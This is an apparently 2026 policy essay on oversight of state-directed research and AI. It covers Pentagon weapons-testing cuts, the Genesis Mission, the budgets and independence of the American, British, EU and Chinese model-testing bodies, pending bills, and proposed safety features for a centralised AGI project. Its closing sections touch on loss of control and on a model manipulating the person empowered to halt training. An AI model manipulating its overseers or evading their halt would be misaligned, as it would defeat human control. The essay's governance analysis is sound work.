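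By mid-2026 the remaining staff were telling GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and too little expertise in electronic warfare. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught, but the cuts were only a year old, and when a test is not run there is no record of what it would have found.

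The public can also see less of what the office does. By 31 July 2026 it had taken all its annual reports off its public website, including ones that had been available for years. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is plausible, since facts that are harmless separately can reveal a good deal together. But the reports had already passed a review for release, and foreign governments have presumably kept copies, so removing the old ones mainly inconveniences Americans.

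### Tests of AI-enabled weapons

Unlike a rifle, software that uses AI may change after it passes a test, and it may behave differently in conditions that its training data did not cover. DOT&E had started to prepare for this before the cuts. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) lists DOT&E's software and AI adviser among the sponsors of the research. DOT&E reported in its *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 that it had dealt with all the comments on a new manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

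It is less clear who will apply the manual. DOT&E's report of March 2026 says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires people skilled in software integration and data analysis. In it, DOT&E also promises to study the gaps that recent cuts have left in the Pentagon's testing workforce. GAO's staffing breakdown doesn't list AI specialists separately, so it doesn't show how many stayed. No public evidence shows that DOT&E dropped a particular AI test because of the order.

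The staff shortage is clearer at another Pentagon office, the Responsible AI Division, which helps project teams apply the department's AI principles. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete that April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

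The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, so the division has about one person for every hundred. This shortage began before Hegseth's order. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the projects, some of which identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, and four said the system's requirements did not align with the principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the survey was too small to show much about the other 290 or so. The principles are only a memo, and the division has no power to enforce them.

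### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of thought have long disagreed about whether any of these arrangements can prevent disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. The loss of the *Thresher*, as the court of inquiry reconstructed it, fits this description well.

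Perrow thought that good management could not solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling need opposite remedies. Operators need freedom to improvise when a complex system behaves unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly. Adding backups may not help either, since each backup is another part that can interact with the rest.

The high-reliability school began at the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They spent time on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. They found leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and junior sailors who could stop a landing if they saw something wrong. Naval Reactors has most of these features.

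Both theories are hard to refute. A follower of Perrow can say that a complex system that has run safely for decades has not had its accident yet, and a high-reliability theorist can say that an organisation that has an accident wasn't reliable after all. The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for better evidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of close calls with American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that ought to have favoured the high-reliability school, because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents.

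Sagan found many more close calls than he expected, and several began with a safety measure. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, including one in Wisconsin where somebody had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

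In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there partly to watch the radar, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. This backup was supposed to help prevent a war, but it could have started one. If a bomb had exploded, it could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, which would have looked very much like a Soviet strike.

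Sagan also found that the military learned less from these events than the high-reliability school would predict. Units had reasons to hide their mistakes, and secrecy kept commands from learning about each other's. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. High-reliability researchers could answer that no American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and that in each case some person or device stopped the sequence in time. That is true, but in one case the outcome depended on an officer happening to reach the runway quickly, which is not a reliable safeguard.

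Sagan's evidence is strongest against the idea that adding backups and discipline will reliably make a dangerous system safe. It doesn't show that accidents are inevitable over any period that matters to a government, and SUBSAFE is good evidence that organisation can reduce them greatly. Operational testing makes sense under both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory, because the unexpected interactions Perrow describes tend to appear only when somebody runs the whole system in realistic conditions, and a high-reliability organisation needs to learn about them early.

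### Why Naval Reactors is hard to copy

The Navy has succeeded partly by making the technical problem easier. It has used variations on one basic type of reactor for decades, and its engineers generally choose proven designs with large margins. In Perrow's terms, it has reduced the complexity of the system as well as managing it better. A programme that tries something new every year cannot rely on proven designs in this way without giving up much of its purpose.

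The organisation also has unusual control over its operators and suppliers. It chooses its operators young, trains them for more than a year, and can remove them at once. Its suppliers depend on it for much of their business. A civilian agency that hires experienced scientists from several competing companies has none of these advantages, and its staff can leave for better-paid jobs when they dislike the rules.

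Rickover's career also shows the risk of this arrangement. He kept his job for more than three decades largely because friends in Congress protected him from the Navy's leaders. He used that protection to insist on expensive precautions, but someone with worse judgement could have used it to suppress doubts. The Army was less successful with its small reactors. In January 1961 one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded and killed all three men on duty after an operator pulled a control rod too far out by hand. The reactor's design meant that withdrawing a single rod could start a runaway reaction, and the people in charge had let it keep running even though its rods had been sticking.

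## Government AI programmes and the bodies that test AI models

NASA owned its shuttles and the US Navy owns its reactors, but the most advanced AI models belong to private companies, which build them mostly with private money and decide when to release them. Governments pay for the use of AI in science and defence, and a few run small centres that test the companies' models for dangerous abilities.

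A government science programme built around AI is a state-directed research programme, but a company's chatbot is not, even if officials test it before release. The main American testing centre examines company models, and its published duties do not include checking the government's own AI research. This makes the usual comparison between a programme and its overseer harder to draw.

### The Genesis Mission

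The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. The department's summary of *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a national initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". The shared platform gives researchers access to government data, supercomputers and AI tools.

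On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. MeriTalk lists some of the planned work. The Department of Veterans Affairs will train models on health records and genetic data to spot disease earlier. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components, including nuclear ones. By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

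The annual funding is unclear because the July announcement, as MeriTalk reported it, gave no period for the $5 billion, and Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor". It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme.

Congress has backed less funding than the headline figure suggests. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft for fiscal 2027 would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. In late November the department was still running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December. Companies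 have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to their models and similar help.

The founding order requires the department to meet rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and to report each year on the platform's progress, users and scientific results. It does not require anyone to assess how the programme's AI systems could cause harm. The July announcement also did not specify a share of the money for safety. The department does some testing of this kind elsewhere. Since 2024, for example, the NNSA has helped the AI company Anthropic check whether its models would reveal dangerous nuclear information.

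Much of Genesis probably needs no special safety budget. A model that predicts when a bridge needs repair can be wrong, but engineers already have ways to check it. The weapons work is different because certification is itself a safety check. If the programme uses AI to speed it up, somebody needs to show that the faster version still catches faults. The founding order also calls for the department to look into robotic laboratories where AI would direct the experiments. In both areas the department would mostly oversee itself, as it does at its nuclear sites.

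### What 0.2 per cent measures

Congress gave the American centre that tests company models $10 million in fiscal 2026. The share for safety that this implies depends heavily on the budget used for comparison, and looks tiny, at 0.2 per cent, against the $5 billion for Genesis.

| Testing money | Programme money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $5bn, as announced | 0.2% |
| $15m, including a loan | $5bn, as announced | 0.3% |
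| $10m | $7.5bn, including companies' contributions | 0.13% |
| $10m | $1bn a year, if the $5bn covers five years | 1% |
| $10m | $500m a year, if it covers ten years | 2% |
| $10m | $467.8m, the Senate's draft ceiling for 2027 | 2.1% |

Even if the periods matched, none of these figures would be a safety share in the sense used so far, because the testing centre spends its money testing commercial models, while the $5 billion pays for research on chronic disease, the power grid and much else. Genesis might be no safer if the centre's budget rose tenfold. Genesis could also have excellent safety staff at the national laboratories whom the 0.2 per cent does not include.

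The figure does say something about priorities, since the same government chose both sums. But the safety share of Genesis itself is unknown.

### The American testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact for testing. The Commerce Department explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security (reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*).

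The centre kept testing despite that language. Under voluntary agreements, developers let its staff examine models before public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards, which matters most for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can join in, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

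CAISI's budget has not grown with this work. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its 2026 budget was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 total to about $15 million.

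A fairer oversight ratio for the centre divides its budget by the number of developers it has agreements with. In August 2024 it signed with two, Anthropic and OpenAI (MeriTalk). In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. Its regular budget per developer therefore fell from $5 million to $2 million, or to $3 million with the loan. Some of its costs are fixed, and test software written for one company's model can often be reused on another's, so the strain is probably smaller than the ratio implies. But the models can now carry out long tasks on their own, which makes each of them harder to test.

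More money would not solve that second problem immediately. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely an AI agent behaves, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A test that checks whether the flight was booked correctly can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

Hiring is also difficult. Kratsios told Congress that people with the right skills can earn far more in private companies, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". The centre has nevertheless attracted some very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended.

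The centre cannot make a company submit a model, and it cannot block a release. NIST says the agreements help by "driving voluntary product improvements". An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a framework in which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

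### Three directors and a halt to publishing

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, partly because it disliked Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026)). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

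The centre also became less open. In May, the Commerce Department removed a description of the three newest testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

The halt was only partial. The centre's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. The assessment rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, about six months older, and its hacking ability as equal to that of an Anthropic model from February. By mid-November, NIST had also published advice on preparing for incidents during model training and testing.

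The halt appears to have applied mainly to American models, though nobody in government has said so. If it did, that would be a serious limit. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart jointly published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the centre once reported openly on domestic companies. It is reasonable to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. But the centre could publish a short summary without those details, and officials have not explained why it doesn't.

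In the autumn the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. The change seems to be mostly in name. The duties in NIST's description of CAISSI are nearly the same as those announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so the centre has a dual mandate of its own.

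### The move towards the White House

The news site The Information reported on 12 October, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

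On 8 November the Associated Press wrote in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads.

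Events earlier in 2026 lend some support to the administration's argument about coordination. The government used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two powerful Anthropic models. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the people with the authority to block a model had not done the testing. The decision came out of a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests appear to have had little influence on it. Access later reopened after pressure from the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff.

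Moving the testers closer to the president could fix this. It might also bring more money, as some people told the Associated Press, and Kratsios has said publicly that the centre needs more resources. But Kratsios also promotes American AI. He announced the $5 billion for Genesis at the same hearing where he backed the testing centre. Staff who report to him may find it harder to deliver a result that would delay an important American model.

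Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also objects that treating model safety as a national security matter, to be settled privately by the executive, pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He seems right about the testing centre's priorities, which were already narrow before the move. Whether the move narrows them further depends on what the White House asks the officials to do, and it has published no instructions.

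### Britain's larger institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work with a much larger budget. According to the Associated Press, the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer, which also counts the loan, puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, or just under $90 million. Both estimates are consistent with the £66 million a year that the institute has advertised to job applicants.

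Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times the American centre's staff. AISI therefore has up to twice as much money per employee, though it gives part of this to outside researchers as grants. Comparing budgets alone would exaggerate the difference in how many people test models.

AISI's extra resources appear to produce results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies write these documents and may have left out American findings that were classified or that the government wanted to keep private. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety research, so the outlet is not neutral on how much the government should spend on it.

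AISI also publishes more, including reports on named models and, in December 2025, on trends across all the models it had tested. Like the American centre, it cannot compel a company to cooperate, and it belongs to a government department that wants the country's AI industry to grow.

The British institute's influence comes largely from its connections. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Closeness to the head of government does not seem to have ruined it as a tester, most plausibly because ministers have not, as far as anyone has reported, removed a director within days or stopped the institute from publishing. CAISI's reporting to Kratsios would be much less worrying if the White House let it publish its results on American models again.

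### The European Union and China

The European Union has given its testers stronger legal powers. The AI Office, set up inside the European Commission in 2024, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand information and examine a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies do not need the office's approval to release a model.

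It is less clear whether the office has enough people to use them. The Commission planned about 140 staff for the whole office, which also promotes AI research and investment. It has not published a regular count of those who can test an advanced model. In 2025 it issued a tender worth about €9 million for outside contractors to help assess the most serious risks, which suggests that it did not expect to do all the testing itself.

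China controls releases more tightly, but mostly for other reasons. Since August 2023 a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, which can reject the registration. Under the technical standard, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. Nearly all the risks on the standard's list concern political content, discrimination, business conduct or personal rights, so a model could pass and still be dangerously good at hacking.

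The nearest Chinese equivalent to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, laboratories and institutes launched in February 2025. Some of its members test models for more extreme dangers. The association has not published a budget or staff count, so any figure for Chinese spending on safety testing would be a guess.

| Body | Resources | Independence | Stop authority |
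|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10m a year, plus a loan | White House removed a director and reportedly halted reports | None |
| UK AISI | About $80m–90m a year | Part of a ministry, but still publishes | None |
| EU AI Office | About 140 planned staff; number of testers unpublished | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI | Commission can order a model's withdrawal or recall |
| China's Cyberspace Administration | Testing budget unpublished | Answers to the Communist Party leadership | Can refuse registration for public services |
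| Genesis Mission | Safety budget unpublished | The Department of Energy largely oversees itself | Lies with the department's managers |

Britain's AISI has the most funding of the testing bodies that publish figures, but it cannot stop a release. Bodies with the power to stop one do not publish how many staff they have for testing. Britain's approach has worked because leading companies have wanted AISI's help. It has not been tested by a case in which AISI objected to a release that a company badly wanted to make.

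### Auditors that companies hire

In September 2026 Trump asked the leading American AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord. The Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and they aim to have a committee of each company's board review that company's compliance by the end of January 2027.

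An external auditor may have better access than a small government centre, and a company can hire one quickly. But the company pays the auditor, and the Associated Press notes that companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are supposed to arrange their own. One answer is that only the government can bring classified knowledge of weapons to the tests. Another is that somebody has to check the auditors, and the accord's published milestones do not provide for such checks.

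New York has started its own programme, and on 10 November it assigned a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models with help from more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out a large gap: the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. From January 2027, a state law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it will not give the centre access to unreleased models.

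### Bills to add money and authority

The bill that has made the most progress would write the federal centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. With five developers, $20 million comes to $4 million per developer, still less than in August 2024. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks the centre needs about $100 million.

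He did not get that figure into the bill, and accounts differ on why. FedScoop reports that he withdrew his amendment because nobody could yet know what the centre would require. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that caps how much such a bill can authorise. The bill would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and weapons expertise but also runs Genesis.

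Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not require companies to follow its advice. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have the centre license private auditors and would require leading developers to use one. Developers could still ignore the auditor's advice.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and a business group's call to let the government halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Trahan is revising a separate bill to require more reporting of incidents and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

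The bill with the strongest power to stop a release is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful new model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The timetable is tight but plausible, since CAISI dated its report on the Chinese model 22 days after the model came out, although CAISI may not have been reviewing several others at the same time.

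The bill lets a developer go ahead if the government misses the deadline, so if the NSA had too few reviewers, an unreviewed model could reach the market. A staff shortage at the FDA, by contrast, delays a new vaccine.

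## Whether the lessons apply to a government-run project to build advanced AI

The government testing centres in the United States and Britain examine models that companies have built. Some people want the government to build the most advanced models itself, and others expect it to do so whether or not that is wise. The aim would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. Such a project would be a state-directed research programme, so the record of reactor, pathogen and spacecraft research is relevant to it, but AI differs from all three in ways that change some of the lessons.

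### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the proposed programme's stated purpose as "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and notes that the Energy Secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later.

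Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a government-run AI project by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he predicts that the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He is more confident that this will happen than that it will go well. By early December 2026 the companies had not merged, and the White House was asking them to police themselves. More recently, Ackerman (2026) called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objecting to leaving such a dangerous technology to oligarchs.

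Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose copying the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project, because Apollo was public and led by civilians. Their version would fund safety research, education, energy supply and technical approaches that companies neglect. They estimate that each historical programme cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, or $100 billion today. One year of such spending would be about 20 times what agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission so far.

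A programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed would be looser, with companies doing the research and the government paying several of them at once and promising to buy what worked. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) also leaves the companies private. It proposes that Genesis concentrate on curing cancer, and that developers promise to use at least 75 per cent of their computing power for serving users rather than for AI that improves itself.

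The usual models for a multinational project are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, a consortium that governments formed to run communications satellites. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, thinks such a body would take too long to set up, and that a project drawing staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep its work secure.

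The nuclear precedent is discouraging too. After World War II, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one explanation, that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. China could easily see an American-led AGI project the same way.

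### How a single project could be safer

Competing companies have a reason to skip precautions. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A single government project could decide when to pause without worrying about domestic competitors.

Suppose that each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of skipping a vital safeguard. The chance that at least one of them does so is

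1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 41 per cent

A single project as careful as the average company would have a 10 per cent chance of skipping the safeguard, compared with a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five companies would skip it. However, a government project could be less careful than the companies, and the risk would be greater than with all five if its own chance of skipping the safeguard exceeded 41 per cent. Foreign developers would also still be competing with it.

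Security is another argument for centralisation. A company's precautions are of little use if a foreign government steals its model and runs it without them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may need government help to prevent theft by well-resourced states. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, oppose a national project but rate its risk of misuse as low, since fewer people would have access to the most capable systems. They also concede that having fewer developers to coordinate would make a later halt easier.

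Aschenbrenner adds that democratic governments should control anything with as much military power as advanced AI. Gibbons sees a similar problem in letting a company head release a powerful model alone and letting a president order a nuclear launch alone. A state project would give elected officials the decision to release a model, but one person might still be able to make it alone.

A government could also pay for tests that no company would fund. Hastings-Woodhouse wants "limit evals", which would measure whether a model could cause large-scale damage, for instance by guiding an amateur through the whole process of making and using a biological weapon. Such tests are expensive and mostly benefit people outside the company that pays for them.

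Only the argument about domestic competition requires a single project. If development stayed private, the government could still pay for tests, help companies guard their models and give a regulator the power to order a pause.

### How it could be more dangerous

Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm other countries. China might speed up its own work or threaten sabotage, and the hurry would leave American researchers less time to notice problems. They rate the project as having a high risk of losing control of the AI, of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime, though these ratings are their own judgements. They rate the risk of losing control as equally high under today's light regulation, which they think carries a higher risk of misuse but lower risks of war and authoritarianism.

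Secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct. A secret AGI project could not hold a public hearing like the one that exposed engineers' doubts about reactor cooling. The project would have to guard its models, but it could still publish its safety methods and reports of its accidents. Detrick's safety methods reached civilian laboratories while much of its weapons research stayed secret.

Secrecy does not guarantee a long lead either. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they succeed, because rivals would probably be close behind. This gives reason to doubt that one project could build up a lead and then use the extra time for safety work.

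Bostrom is more worried about concentrated power. In Congress, only a few leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. AGI could automate surveillance, propaganda and policing, so whoever controlled the project might no longer need many people's cooperation to seize power.

His alternative is private development under government regulation, with shareholders from around the world. The advantage is that the regulator stays separate from the operator. But he would also let the government subsidise a company and buy its shares, which would give officials a stake in its success. He accepts that ordinary rule-making could fall behind AI, and suggests that officials meet regularly with the company or work inside it. Officials working that closely with the company might find it harder to order a halt.

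A state project would have a severe dual mandate problem, because the government would sponsor, operate and oversee it. The Department of Energy already combines these roles at its weapons sites, where the outside safety board can only advise. If the president believed that the balance of power depended on the project, another agency would find it very hard to stop.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

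Much of the case for hurrying rests on the belief that a rival is close behind. American scientists and officials have twice started a crash weapons programme because of such a belief, and both times they were badly wrong about the rival.

In August 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd drafted a letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, urging work on an atomic bomb. Their fear that Germany would build one first was reasonable, since German scientists had recently discovered nuclear fission, but in June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb programme. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he left the Manhattan Project, the only scientist to resign for that reason. Officials kept him from telling his colleagues why by threatening to deport him.

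In the late 1950s, secret American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, and the United States rushed to build its own. A new estimate in 1961 found four Soviet missiles, compared with about 40 American ones. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been countering an illusory threat. Secrecy helped the mistake persist. The Army and Navy had doubted the higher figures, but few people could examine the evidence. The government classified the corrected estimate above top secret.

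Soviet leaders made a similar error about biological weapons. They expanded their secret programme partly because they assumed the United States was also cheating on the 1972 convention, when in fact it had given up its weapons.

Historians can't show when nuclear weapons or long-range missiles would have appeared without these mistakes. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested one in 1949. The lesson is therefore that governments should find out what a rival is doing before starting a crash programme, and keep checking.

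Leaders' beliefs about the race affect safety because they determine how risky a delay seems. Situational Awareness describes leaders deciding whether to postpone a training run by three months because the safety results are ambiguous. Suppose the delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and losing the race would be a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. If the leaders think waiting raises their chance of losing by 20 points, that is as bad as a 4-point rise in the chance of catastrophe, so they will press on. If they think waiting raises it by only 5 points, that is equivalent to a 1-point rise, so they should wait. An exaggerated intelligence report about a rival could therefore lead them to press on even if they judged the AI's risks correctly.

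Chinese companies are competing with American ones, but that is little evidence that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls the panic over the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, although later analysis suggested that people could have predicted its performance from existing trends.

### Seven safety features and their precedents

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised US project to develop AGI safer, but takes no position on whether there should be one. Most of the features have a fairly close precedent in the older programmes.

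| Proposed feature | Precedent | Does the precedent support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt reports of dangerous abilities, and a protected channel for dissent | NASA's booster joints | Yes, but headquarters heard about the joints in 1985 and kept flying |
| Authority for any technical worker to halt training | Aircraft carrier crews, who can stop a landing | Yes |
| A board of experts whose approval is binding | The FDA and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Yes for the power, much less for the method of appointment |
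| Separate teams for audit and for estimating risk | NASA's safety staff and the Pentagon's testing office | Yes, if the people under review cannot cut their budgets |
| An intelligence unit separate from the builders | The missile gap | Yes, if its corrections reach the people making decisions |
| Research on how to verify treaties | The Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, since the Soviet Union hid its violations for years |
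| Limits on how much AI may speed up the research | The growth of biodefence laboratories | Yes, since the laboratories outgrew their inspectors |

The proposed right to stop work is unusually strong. A worker who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have the training run halted by contacting one person. That person would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Before training resumed, the developers would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The burden of proof would therefore fall on those who want to proceed. Thiokol's managers wrongly reversed that burden on the night before Challenger's launch, when they expected engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

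Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an opponent could misuse this right to disrupt the project, but managers could review a false alarm within an hour or so. The greater danger is that nobody would use the right. Alvin Weinberg's experience at Oak Ridge suggests that raising safety concerns may end a person's career. The proposal tries to address this by letting a representative argue an anonymous employee's case before a panel, with a right of appeal. The panel would have to resolve the dispute, whereas nobody in the genome project had to answer its ethics researchers.

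Fast reporting is easier to arrange. The proposal borrows from CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster reporting could help if a model suddenly showed a dangerous ability, but it would not have helped NASA's managers, who misjudged information they already had.

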